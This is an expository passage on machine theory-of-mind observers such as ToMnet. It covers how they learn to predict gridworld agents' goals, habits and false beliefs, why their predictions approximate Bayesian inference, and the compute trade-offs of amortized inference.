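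### Training on goal labels

Trait-ToM also differs from ToMnet in what it learns to predict. Its loss has terms for the agent's preferred colour and current intention, so the observer can report a goal directly. The researchers assume that agents disclose their intentions during training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in a cooking game. Its network gives the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion, and learns from labels the game supplies.

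Goal labels are easy to obtain for hand-written agents, because their programs specify the goal. For trained agents, the designers know only what they rewarded, which may not be the agent's goal. ToMCAT, an observer built by Sequeira and colleagues, watches agents that learned the same cooking game by reinforcement learning, each with its own reward weights for events such as delivering soup or dropping an onion. One head predicts whether each of a teammate's weights is positive, negative or zero. If training had left an agent with a goal that differed from its reward, this head would still learn to predict the reward. ToMnet avoids this problem because its losses compare its predictions only with what agents did.

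Labels could also come from the observer itself. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) describes a system that trains its observer on an agent's own actions and beliefs, assuming that other agents work the same way. This doesn't require access to other agents' internal states, but the observer could make wrong predictions about agents that are built differently.

Some designs change ToMnet's modules rather than its labels. ToMnet-N, which appears in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), has no mental-state net and predicts one action at a time. Its designers hoped to keep it from relying on superficial cues in the recordings. Removing the mental-state net may make action predictions worse, since doing so in the original ToMnet tests raised the action loss from 0.73 to 0.86. Doering and colleagues divide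 the observer's internal representation into explicit parts for beliefs and desires.

### Observers that belong to a team

ToMnet observes the whole environment without acting in it. In ToMCAT, the observer is one of two cooks who have to make soup together, and it sees its teammate only through its own partial view of the kitchen. The teammate's behavior depends partly on the observer's, so every module also receives the observer's own reward weights. The rest of the observer is close to ToMnet, with character and mental-state embeddings of eight numbers each. These embeddings go to a diffusion model, a generative model that here produces plans for both cooks.

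Sequeira and colleagues tested the system with teammates drawn from seven reward profiles. When it had four recorded episodes of the teammate, the pair delivered about 1.2 soups per episode, compared with 0.7 when the planner knew only its own role. Without the recordings, the system had to form its character embedding from the episode in progress, and the pair delivered only 0.6. Pairs of agents that had trained together delivered 2.1.

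These "unknown" teammates had the same seven profiles as before, so unfamiliar goals can't explain the drop. It more likely happened because training had always supplied four recordings, as the researchers suggest. Averaging or adding lets a network accept any number of episodes, but it learns to use one or none well only if training includes such cases.

Ni and colleagues group the training partners by how well they play with one another, then train a separate intention network and a separate cooking policy for each group. When a new partner arrives, the system infers which group it most resembles and uses that group's policy, whereas ToMnet would describe the partner with an embedding. Using a limited number of groups simplifies the choice of policy, but the system has to treat a partner whose habits fall between two groups as a member of one.

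### Observers built on stored memories

A learned observer doesn't have to be a neural network. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2020), in *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind*, built one from a psychological theory of how people make decisions from experience. It stores each observed step as an instance: where the agent was, what it did and how things turned out. To evaluate an action a in state s, it averages the stored outcomes xᵢ, weighting each by the probability pᵢ of retrieving that instance from memory:

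V(s, a) = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ

An instance's retrieval probability rises with its activation, which is ln Σ (t − t′)^(−d) plus random noise. The sum is over the earlier times t′ at which the instance occurred, and d controls how fast memories fade. With the standard settings, and ignoring the noise, an instance from one step ago is about seven times as likely to be retrieved as one from four steps ago. The order of observations can therefore affect the prediction, unlike in ToMnet, which sums over episodes.

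Remembered positions help little in a maze with a new layout. The observer therefore first infers which object is the agent's goal, using the objects the agent has consumed or, if only one step is available, the direction the agent moved. It then uses the inferred reward to predict the agent's path. The designers specified this reward inference as an explicit step, which ToMnet lacks.

Across 100 agents trained by a simple reinforcement learning method, the observer correctly predicted the next action 52% of the time and the object consumed 69% of the time, with margins of error of 8 and 9 points. Random guessing would get 25% on either, since there were four actions and four objects. The researchers did not test the observer and ToMnet on the same agents, so the results don't show which is better. The observer needs far less data than ToMnet, working from a few observed episodes with standard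 parameter values not fitted to the task. Its main purpose is to model human observers, and Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) report that its predictions agreed well with those of people who watched the same kind of agent.

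## Why a trained observer approximates Bayesian inference, and what that costs

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet only to predict behaviour, without giving it Bayes' rule or a prior. Yet after it observed an agent take a single long or short walk, its predictions changed much as they would under Bayesian inference. This is because a network that minimises the training loss makes the same predictions as a Bayesian observer whose prior is the training population.

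### From log loss to Bayes' rule

Suppose a program draws each training agent from a population in which type θ has probability P(θ). An agent's type includes everything about it that affects its behaviour, such as its favourite object and its penalty for moving. The network receives data D, which includes the agent's past behaviour and the new maze, and assigns a probability q(a | D) to each possible next action a. If the agent then takes action a, the loss is −log q(a | D).

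Now take all the examples that share the same D, and let P(a | D) be the fraction of them in which action a comes next. The average loss on these examples is

−Σₐ P(a | D) log q(a | D) = H(D) + KL(D)

The entropy H(D) is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because D does not fully determine the next action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(D) measures how far the network's probabilities are from P(a | D). It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Training can't change H(D), so the lowest possible loss comes from predicting exactly P(a | D). By the ordinary rules of probability,

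P(a | D) = Σ_θ P(θ | D) P(a | θ, D), where P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) P(D | θ)

This is the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions for all types of agent, weighting each type by its posterior probability. The prior P(θ) is the distribution of types in the training population. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) derives this result for networks with memory in general.

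Counting examples gives the same answer. In the orange-and-green experiment, ordinary and high-cost agents each account for about half of the walks to the nearest object. If green is far away in the next maze, only about half of the agents that took a short walk to green will go there again. A network that learns this frequency makes the correct Bayesian prediction without being told each agent's type. Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as already filtered, in effect, by Bayes' rule.

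The argument needs only examples of how each type of agent behaves, whereas inverse planning needs a formula for that behavior. Nobody can write down such a formula for agents trained by reinforcement learning, but anyone with access to the agents can run them and record what they do.

The same reasoning applies to ToMnet's other outputs. The best consumption prediction is the probability that agents with this history take the object, and the best successor representation is the average of those agents' maps. If two goals produced identical behaviour in all of the population's mazes, a network could reach the lowest possible loss without distinguishing them.

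The prior also matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose one type makes up a fraction p of the population, and a Bayesian observer predicts a series of actions by an agent of that type. The observer's total loss is at most ln(1/p) higher than if it had known the type from the start, however long the series is. For high-cost agents, this bound is 1.6 if they make up a fifth of the population and 4.6 if they make up one in a hundred. If the type is missing from the population, there is no bound.

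### What has to be true in practice

The derivation describes the best possible predictor. A real network gets close to it only with enough capacity, enough data and successful optimisation, and even then the result applies only to agents from the population used in training.

A network has enough capacity if it can represent the best predictor. To do so, its memory must distinguish any two histories that require different predictions. Ortega and colleagues note that in the worst case the number of such histories grows exponentially with their length, although in many tasks a network can treat large groups of histories as equivalent.

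An observer has enough data when its average loss on the training examples is close to its average over the whole population. With too few agents, a network can do well in training by memorising them, and its prior then covers only those agents instead of the population they came from. This was a risk for ToMnet, whose 120 training agents came from only 30 trained networks. But its action loss was 0.72 on new episodes from the training agents and 0.73 on the test agents, so it can't have relied much on memorising individuals. A version without the character net had a larger gap, with losses of 0.83 and 0.98.

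If optimisation succeeds, training finds the best predictor that the network can represent. Even if it only partly succeeds, any reduction in the average loss over the population brings the predictions closer to the Bayesian ones on average, because H(D) is fixed.

When the test agents come from the training population, this average also applies to them. But a network can still do badly on a rare history, because rare histories have little effect on its loss. In *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2019), Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues use this idea to explain human errors. They propose that people learn to make inferences that suit the questions they usually face, and so give too little weight to the evidence or to the prior when a question is unusual. Even a perfectly trained network has a related weakness. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations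 as if they knew how uncertain to be, so they don't become more cautious when they lack knowledge.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, proved how some of these conditions trade off in a network that resembles an observer. The network encodes each example separately, averages the results and passes the average to a second network along with the query. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its expected squared distance from the Bayesian prediction is at most

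m^(−2s/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

Here m is the number of features the network computes, N is the number of training sequences, p is the number of examples in each, d is the dimension of an example, and s measures how smooth the target function is. A larger m reduces the first term but increases the second, so a bigger network needs more data to benefit from its size. If the test inputs come from a different distribution, the bound gains a penalty proportional to the distance between the two distributions. The theorem concerns regression with independent examples, so it gives no bound for behaviour in mazes. The penalty covers unfamiliar inputs, such as new kinds of maze, but not new kinds of agent.

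### A population with a known Bayesian answer

To compare ToMnet with exact inference, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents simple enough that the Bayesian answer has a formula. Each agent ignored the maze and chose among the five actions with its own fixed probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1). The distribution's parameter α controls how even those probabilities are. At α = 0.01 nearly every agent almost always repeats one action, while at α = 3 most agents use all five.

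Each value of α defined a species. For each species, the researchers sampled 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet on them. For every example, the network received 0 to 10 past episodes, each cut to a single action, and predicted the agent's first action in a new maze.

If an agent has taken action a in n_a of N observations, the exact posterior predictive probability that it takes a next is

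(α + n_a) / (5α + N)

The observer predicts as if it had already seen each action α times before the agent did anything. With no observations, every action has a probability of 0.2 in both species. After the agent moves left once, the probability that it moves left again rises to 1.01/1.05, or 0.96, in the species with α = 0.01, but only to 4/16, or 0.25, in the species with α = 3.

After both one and five observations of the same action, ToMnet's predictions were close to the exact values for each species, without it being given the formula or the value of α. Rabinowitz and colleagues considered this unsurprising, given what was already known about neural networks and inference, and offered it as evidence that the first step in reasoning about other agents is an inference problem.

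An observer needs little capacity to model this population. Over 12 million sequences of up to ten actions are possible, but the formula depends only on how often each action occurred, which leaves 3,003 possible sets of counts. ToMnet's character embedding had just two numbers in this experiment. Agents were arranged in it by the actions they had taken most often, and the more times an agent had been seen taking an action, the further out it lay in that action's direction.

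Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, repeated this kind of comparison on a larger scale. They trained small recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks with known optimal solutions. One of the prediction tasks drew its probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution over three outcomes. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the exact solutions, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour. They also compared the networks' memories with the counts that an exact method keeps. The two corresponded well in most respects, but the networks seemed to store some irrelevant details, such as whether heads came before tails.

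All of these tests use problems with a known exact answer. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal solution, or training may fail to find it. Nobody can calculate H(D) for agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it is impossible to tell how much of ToMnet's action loss of 0.73 is unavoidable uncertainty and how much is error. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes the same difficulty with language models. Without a known posterior, researchers can't distinguish Bayesian computation from heuristics that give similar answers.

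### Inferring the species and the individual together

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained one ToMnet on a mixture of the α = 0.01 and α = 3 species. This network has to infer both which species an agent belongs to and what that agent tends to do, which statisticians call hierarchical inference.

If the two species are equally common, the exact predictions for an agent that keeps repeating one action are as follows.

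| Times the agent has repeated the action | α = 0.01 only | α = 3 only | Equal mixture | Probability that the agent is from α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first action reveals nothing about the species, because all five actions are equally likely to come first in both. If the second action matches the first, the odds that the agent belongs to the repetitive species rise to almost four to one, and if it differs, the probability of that species falls to 5%. The trained network adapted its predictions to the species in this way, without species labels or any change to its design. It had learned a prior with two peaks, which the single-species networks did not need.

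More recently, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) measured this sort of inference more precisely. It trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on pairs of symbols that follow a hidden rule. A program picked a class of rules and then a rule from that class, much as one might pick a species and then an agent. In one test, the network had to distinguish rules that swap symbols in pairs from rules that move them in cycles of three. Its implied probability for the class was within 0.001 of the exact value on average.

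The same experiments show that a network can have enough capacity and information and still fail to learn. One class of rules added a fixed number to every symbol, wrapping round after the last. The network learned to recognise this class when the symbols were ordinary integers, and also when they were relabelled in a single way that stayed the same throughout training. It failed completely when the program gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence, even though a header at the start of each sequence supplied those meanings. A network 112 times larger failed too. The network could read the header and do the arithmetic, but it did not learn to combine them. An observer might likewise miss a difference between agents that is present in its recordings, if recognising that difference takes several steps of calculation.

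### The amortization gap

Using the same weights for every agent lets a trained observer make inferences with little compute, but it also introduces error that separate calculations for each agent would avoid.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, contrasted amortized inference with "memoryless" inference, which repeats the full calculation even for a question it has just answered. They asked people to judge whether army officers would accept a bribe and defect, given what other officers had done. People answered a hard question faster if they had already answered a simpler question that was part of it. Their answer to the hard question also tended to follow from their earlier answer, so an error in the earlier answer could carry over. The paper notes that a stored inference may be inaccurate for a slightly different question.

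Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this loss of accuracy in models of images. Their models assume that a few hidden variables generate each image. An encoder network looks at the image and outputs an approximate posterior for those variables, usually a simple bell-shaped distribution. This approximation can have two kinds of error. There is an approximation gap if the true posterior has a shape that no bell-shaped distribution can match, and an amortization gap if the encoder fails to pick the best bell-shaped distribution for that image. To separate the two, they optimised the distribution for each image individually, without the encoder. They measured both gaps in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

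| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap accounted for about half of the total error on the easiest images and nearly three quarters on the hardest. A larger encoder reduced the gap to 1.11 for digits and 3.09 for clothing. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity can fit the training set closely but generalise badly.

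ToMnet's action output can represent any set of probabilities for the five actions, so it has no approximation gap. Any difference between its predictions and the exact posterior predictive is an amortization gap. The consumption output has both gaps. Its approximation gap arises because it gives each object a separate probability, so it cannot represent that an agent that takes the pink object will not also take the blue one.

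The gap may widen as one network covers more kinds of agent. *CogFormer* (2026) tested a similar change by training one network to estimate the parameters of many cognitive models, mathematical models of how people make decisions. With the same number of simulations, its errors were within about 15% of those of networks trained on a single model. The estimates of individual parameters were very similar, but the shared network was detectably worse at capturing how the parameters vary together. More simulations reduced the difference. An observer might similarly estimate an agent's favourite object and its movement penalty well separately, but miss that a short walk makes certain combinations of the two more likely.

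### When training pays for itself

Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described amortization as an upfront investment of computation. Whether it pays off depends on how many inferences follow. Let T be the cost of training, c_net the cost of one inference by the network and c_plan the cost of one inference by a planner. After n inferences, the network has cost T + n × c_net in total and the planner n × c_plan. The network becomes cheaper after

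n = T / (c_plan − c_net)

inferences. If planning costs no more than running the network, this never happens. ToMnet's random agents are an example, because the exact answer takes only a couple of additions and one division.

As a rule of thumb, training on an example takes about three times as much computation as making a prediction from it. ToMnet's other experiments used two million batches of 16 examples, so the training computation T equals roughly 96 million predictions. If planning takes 100 times as much computation as one prediction, the network saves as much computation as its training used after about 970,000 inferences. If planning takes only 10 times as much, this requires almost 11 million inferences.

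These estimates leave out the agents' own training. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 660 agents for more than 100 million steps each, or over 66 billion steps in total, about 2,000 for every example that a single ToMnet trained on. Several experiments shared these agents, so only part of that total should count toward any one observer. Someone observing agents that already exist can leave out their training altogether, but someone who has to train a population just to teach the observer should include that training in T, and it may well be the largest part.

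The amount of computation a planner needs also depends on the setting. In a fixed environment, a planner can store its plans and reuse them, so a network would save little once the planning is done. Each ToMnet query used a new maze, so a planner would have had to plan from scratch every time. But the mazes had only 121 squares, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer planned for a taxi problem of about that size in 2.2 seconds. Amortization should be more useful in larger environments or when agents have uncertain beliefs, though training would probably take more computation in those cases too.

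Training a network for a narrower task makes T much smaller. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, 2017) inferred where a simulated drone was heading when it might first fly to an unknown waypoint. The system kept the planner but used a network to guess the waypoint, trained on 10,000 runs of the planner on one map with one starting point. It could then produce a sample of the drone's likely goal in a median of 115 milliseconds. Since the network learned only that map, a new map would require more training. Any observer would also need more training if the population of agents it observes changed. If the agents change before the network reaches its break-even point, retraining adds another T to the amount not yet recovered.

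Response time sometimes matters more than total computation. A robot that has to react to a pedestrian needs a quick answer, so its designers may accept a training run that uses more computation than it ever saves. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose a network partly for its speed, but they did not time ToMnet against a planner, so their results don't show whether it was faster in mazes this small, or by how much.

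## What ToMnet learned about trained agents

ToMnet closely matched exact Bayesian inference on agents that ignored the maze and had no goals. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested it on agents with goals. Some planned perfect routes with a full view of the maze. Others were trained with reinforcement learning, saw at most the squares around them, and could be wrong about the rest of the maze.

### Agents that plan their routes

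The planning agents used value iteration in mazes with up to four random walls. Each lost 0.05 for walking into a wall as well as the usual 0.01 per move, and an episode ended after 31 steps if the agent had not reached an object. The agents differed almost only in their favourite object.

In the first experiment, ToMnet received one complete episode and then the start of a new maze. Its predictions of the agent's next move, final object and route closely resembled what the agent then did. This is fairly easy because a complete episode normally ends with the agent on its favourite object.

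The researchers then made the task harder by showing ToMnet only snapshots, each with one position and one move from a past episode. If the agent steps right, it could be heading for any object on its right, which in an open maze is about half of them. Each snapshot comes from a different maze, so it eliminates roughly half of the wrong colours that remain. An ideal observer would start with three wrong colours and have about 0.1 left on average after five snapshots. ToMnet saw up to ten snapshots, and its predictions improved as it saw more.

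One version of ToMnet summarised each agent in two numbers. In a plot of these numbers for 100 agents, those with no snapshots lay in the centre and the others were grouped around it by favourite object.

The conference version of the paper compares these predictions with those of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function by assuming that the agent plans well. Rabinowitz and colleagues found the two methods similarly accurate across 16,000 sampled agents. A network could not have done much better here, because these agents were planners, as the Bayesian method assumes. The researchers accept that a network needs more data when agents are noisy-rational planners, but they argue that it has an advantage with other agents. They leave open whether its performance would hold up in more complex problems.

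In the third experiment, the one with the orange and green objects, ToMnet saw up to five complete episodes of each agent. The evidence is a set of example mazes with no overall accuracy figure, so it shows that ToMnet can tell a strong preference from a dislike of walking, but not how often it does so correctly.

### Three species of trained agent

The trained agents belonged to the three species described earlier: blind, sighted without memory, and sighted with memory. Blind agents had memory but sensed only their own last action and reward. Reinforcement learning can also give each network habits that no one designed, and an observer can learn about them only by watching.

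Rabinowitz and colleagues showed ToMnet past episodes from one agent of each species and had it predict where each would go from the same position in the same maze. All the agents were rewarded for the pink object, and ToMnet had to recognise each species from its past behaviour. It predicted that the blind agent would continue until it hit a wall and then turn, that the sighted agent without memory would take whatever objects it came across, and that the sighted agent with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

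ToMnet predicted the 120 held-out agents better with both embeddings than with neither, as the earlier loss figures show. Those figures are averages over all three species, and the researchers don't report losses for each species separately.

To test whether the gain came simply from the extra parameters, the researchers shuffled embeddings among the 16 examples in a batch. The table shows the losses on held-out agents when they shuffled either embedding or both.

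| Embeddings used | Next action | Objects consumed | Successor representation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both correct | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Mental-state embedding shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Character embedding shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both shuffled | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |
| Network trained with neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |

With both embeddings shuffled, the object loss was more than twice that of a network with no embeddings. Wrong information raises the loss more than missing information because it leads to confident wrong predictions. For example, if an agent does not take the pink object, a network that gave pink a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 0.29 on that object, while one that gave it 0.95 has a loss of 3.0. The action loss of 2.02 is even higher than the 1.61 that a network would get by giving all five actions the same probability.

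These figures probably understate the damage from a wrong preference. There were only four possible favourites, so about a quarter of the shuffled character embeddings would have come from an agent with the right favourite.

Shuffling the mental-state embedding did less harm, and ToMnet still predicted the final object better than it did with no embeddings. It therefore seems to predict the final object mostly from past episodes. This result is harder to interpret, though, because the mental-state embedding is laid out like a map. An embedding from another example describes a different maze, so the higher losses could come from the wrong maze layout as much as from wrong information about the agent.

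### What a compressed embedding contains

The shuffling test shows that ToMnet relies on the character embedding, but does not show what the embedding contains. An embedding of two numbers had been enough for planning agents, but ToMnet trained poorly with one that small on the three species. It trained well with eight numbers, but the researchers could find no clear structure in them. They suggest that the prediction net was deep enough to decode a disorganised embedding, so training put no pressure on the character net to organise it.

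They added that pressure with a variational information bottleneck, which makes the network pay for the information it passes on. The character net now outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the eight dimensions, and the prediction net receives a random draw from that bell curve. Training adds a penalty of β times the following amount for each dimension:

D = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

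This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a dimension matches the standard curve for every agent, the penalty is zero and the draw is pure noise. To pass information about an agent to the prediction net, the character net has to move the mean or narrow the curve. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, for example, D is 3.8. The researchers raised β gradually from 0 to 0.01, so by the end of training this dimension would add 0.038 to the loss. Using it would lower the total loss only if it reduced the prediction loss by more than that. They put a similar penalty on the mental-state embedding.

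With the bottleneck in place, four of the eight dimensions went unused. Two of the others separated the three species, and the remaining two separated agents by preferred object, although ToMnet had been given no labels for either. For blind agents, the two preference dimensions stayed at the standard curve, which means that ToMnet recorded no preference. These agents cannot see colours, so they cannot head for the object they are rewarded for reaching. Their behaviour therefore does not reveal which object that is, and the embedding describes only what can be learned from behaviour.

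The bottleneck also revealed a previously unknown difference among the sighted agents without memory, which formed two clusters. The researchers gave the prediction net the average embedding of each cluster and compared the moves it predicted in the same mazes. One cluster went round anticlockwise and the other clockwise. An agent without memory cannot keep track of where it has been, but it can explore by keeping a wall on one side, and these agents had learned to keep it either on their left or on their right.

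This finding rests on only ten trained networks. Each was used in four versions with the object colours swapped, which gave the 40 held-out agents of this species. Swapping colours should not affect which way an agent follows a wall, so the two clusters probably reflect how those ten networks happened to turn out. The difference between the clusters is still convincing, because it is directly visible in the predicted moves.

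ToMnet's training does not distinguish habits, such as wall-following, from goals. In this experiment, the bottleneck put preferences into their own dimensions, but its penalty depends only on the amount of information, so preferences may not separate as neatly in other populations.

### Objects that move out of sight

The Sally–Anne test is a classic test of whether children understand false beliefs. A doll called Sally hides a marble and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it while Sally is away. A child who understands that Sally's belief is now false expects her to look in the old place. Infants and apes cannot answer questions about this, so experimenters measure where they expect the character to go, for example by tracking their eyes. Rabinowitz and colleagues similarly tested ToMnet by examining its predictions of behaviour.

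In their mazes, each time an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a one-in-ten chance that the other four objects would instantly swap places. An agent saw only the changes inside its window. The agents had trained with these swaps and had learned to look for their object when they found it missing. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 sighted agents with memory and tested it on 40 others.

In the first scenario, which was built by hand, an agent saw its preferred blue object and walked away to the subgoal. A swap then moved the object, and the agent had the chance to turn back. If the object had been within two squares of the subgoal, the agent could see the swap and became much less likely to turn back. If the object had been farther away, the swap made no difference to what the agent did next. ToMnet could see the whole maze, including the object's new position, but it correctly predicted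 that an agent that had missed the swap would head for the old position.

To check that this was not peculiar to one scenario, the researchers sampled ordinary mazes and let agents run until they reached the subgoal. They kept the episodes in which the agent had already seen its preferred object, then compared what it would do next with and without a swap. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of action probabilities, P and Q:

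JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The measure is zero if the swap changes nothing and reaches ln 2, about 0.69, if the two sets have no action in common. The researchers calculated it for both the agent's real policy and ToMnet's predictions.

The real policies often changed when the swap was within two squares and did not change when it was farther away. ToMnet's predictions also changed most for nearby swaps, but the effect faded gradually with distance, so ToMnet overestimated the effect of distant swaps. Every agent in this experiment had the same five-by-five window, so an ideal observer could have learned the exact limit. The gradual fade is therefore an error, though a small one compared with the pattern that ToMnet got right. Its successor representations also correctly showed agents changing course later, after a swap they had not seen.

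Another version mixed agents whose windows ranged from three-by-three to nine-by-nine squares. An agent with the largest window can see a swap three squares away, but one with the smallest can't. ToMnet had to infer the size of an agent's window from its past episodes, and it correctly predicted that distant swaps would affect agents with large windows more.

The agents did not always respond sensibly. In one example, an agent's preferred object appeared right next to it, but the agent became only slightly more likely to step towards the object. One move later, it almost always turned back towards it. Agents with three-by-three windows reacted more strongly to adjacent swaps. The researchers speculate that these agents had to respond at once because one step could take the object out of view, while agents with larger windows could wait. A Boltzmann observer would treat the delay as a random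 slip, but a network trained on such agents can learn to expect it.

ToMnet showed qualitatively the same pattern even when it had never seen a swap in training. The researchers recorded the same agents in mazes where objects stayed put, trained ToMnet on those recordings, and then tested it with swaps. The Bayesian argument does not predict this result, because it covers only situations that occur in the training population. ToMnet probably learns much of what the test requires from ordinary episodes. It always sees every object, but the agents can head only for objects they have seen, so ToMnet has to learn how an agent's behaviour depends on what has come into view. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute the result to the experience of watching competent agents with limited vision, not to ToMnet's architecture, which they call straightforward.

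### Whether a simpler rule could pass the test

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Mind the gap* that a network could pass tests like these by combining positions and distances, without representing beliefs. They do not claim that ToMnet did so.

The objection has some merit because an agent's window is a square centred on the agent, so whether the agent sees a swap depends only on the swap's distance. A network could give the right answer either by tracking what the agent had seen or by ignoring changes more than two squares away. ToMnet's gradual boundary looks somewhat like a distance rule. ToMnet's success without swaps in training doesn't rule out such a rule, because the network could have learned it from ordinary episodes.

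However, a rule that ignored distant objects could not predict that an agent will walk back to an object it saw earlier and left behind, which ToMnet predicted in the hand-built scenario. In the mixed population, the rule would also have to use a different distance for each agent. ToMnet must therefore have learned something more flexible, which used the agent's earlier path and its apparent range of vision. It is harder to say whether this amounts to representing a belief. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not run either of two tests that could help settle this. One would separate distance from visibility, for instance by having walls block the agents' view. Aru and colleagues instead recommend looking inside the network, by finding the part that seems to encode the relevant mental state and checking whether the predictions fail without it.

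Nguyen and colleagues repeated the basic result in a swap test with their own key-and-door agents and their own version of ToMnet. While an agent fetched the key, its door might change places with another. They measured how much a swap changed each agent's successor representation and compared that with the change ToMnet predicted. The correlation was 0.93 for agents with three-by-three windows and fell steadily to 0.85 for those with nine-by-nine windows. Trait-ToM did slightly better, at 0.94 and 0.86. These high correlations show that ToMnet predicted larger changes where the real changes were larger, but they do not rule out a consistent overestimate.

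The same researchers gave the predictions to an assistant that could suggest actions to an agent whose door had moved. Agents with this help reached the door more often than agents on their own, so the predictions were accurate enough to be useful even if they came from a simple rule.

ToMnet did worse on a test that demanded more memory. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) called the original swap test simple "to some extent" in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* and built a harder one with three rooms. An agent sees some keys in the first room, passes through a second room with distracting objects, and learns in the third which key it needs. The keys may change places while the agent is out of the first room. The observer sees only the room the agent is in, and when the agent returns to the first room, the observer must predict its movements. This requires remembering both where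 the keys used to be and which one the agent wants.

ToMnet's predictions were less accurate than those of a network that could look up individual moments from earlier in the episode. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to ToMnet compressing everything it has seen into a summary, which loses details from long ago. They compared their own design with their own copy of ToMnet, so the size of the gap may differ for other versions. Their explanation is plausible, though, and the original mazes could not have revealed this limit because episodes there lasted at most 51 steps and the observer could always see everything.

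Nguyen and Gonzalez object that Rabinowitz and colleagues did not validate ToMnet's results against human observers. This omission matters less for predicting artificial agents than it would for modeling human psychology, because experimenters can run the agents and see what they do.

### Predicting beliefs directly

The swap tests reveal an agent's belief only if that belief affects what the agent does. To get predictions of the beliefs themselves, Rabinowitz and colleagues changed the agents as well as the observer. They gave each agent's network an extra output that estimated where every object was. For each of the five objects, this output assigned a probability to each of the maze's 121 squares and to the object being absent. The agents learned to make these estimates by comparing them with the true locations during training.

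ToMnet then got a matching output, which learned to predict the agent's estimates from its movements alone. It predicted that the estimates would change after a visible swap and stay the same after a hidden one, though the boundary between the two cases was again soft. It also learned that agents with smaller windows were more likely to have false beliefs.

With an information bottleneck, two dimensions of the character embedding separated agents by the size of their window, and three dimensions separated them by preferred object. Blind agents and those with three-by-three windows were easy to tell apart. Agents with seven-by-seven and nine-by-nine windows overlapped, probably because they behave so similarly that the distinction is difficult to learn or barely improves the predictions.

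The estimates are a limited measure of belief because the agent's policy does not use them. The policy and the estimates draw on the same internal memory but may use it differently, so an agent could produce a correct estimate and still act as if the object were somewhere else. ToMnet learned to predict this additional output of the agent's network, which is good evidence of the information the agent has stored but less direct evidence of the information it acts on.

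The method also needs the agents' own beliefs as training labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues expected this to prevent it from scaling in its original form, since real agents rarely disclose their beliefs so completely and nobody can predict beliefs about every aspect of the world. Doering and colleagues still take their belief labels from a simulator. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) reports competitive belief predictions without such labels, but on text-based tests rather than recorded movements.

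### Which agents counted as new

All these results come from tests on trained agents that ToMnet had not seen during its own training. The more these agents differed from the ones it had seen, the stronger the evidence that ToMnet generalizes.

The researchers trained 660 networks, covering five window sizes, two architectures (with and without memory) and two network depths. Each of the 20 combinations had 33 networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the random events in its training. The researchers randomly split the best 20 networks from each combination evenly between ToMnet's training and test sets, then made four agents from each network by exchanging object colours.

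Exchanging colours prevents ToMnet from using a network's peculiar habits to predict its preferred colour, because every network appears once with each preference. ToMnet has to learn the preference from the objects that the agent approaches.

But using several versions of each network also makes the test set look larger than it is. The 40 held-out agents in the first false-belief experiment, for example, came from only ten networks. If ToMnet predicts one version of a network badly, it is likely to make the same mistake with the other three. The published losses have no error bars, but comparing the training and held-out agents gives a rough idea of how much the losses vary. ToMnet's successor loss was 2.16 on new episodes from its training agents and 2.04 on the held-out agents, and its object loss was 0.16 and 0.14. ToMnet is unlikely to be better at predicting agents it has never seen,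 so the held-out networks probably happened to be slightly easier to predict. Differences of this size between versions of ToMnet would therefore mean little, but the improvements from the two embeddings are much larger.

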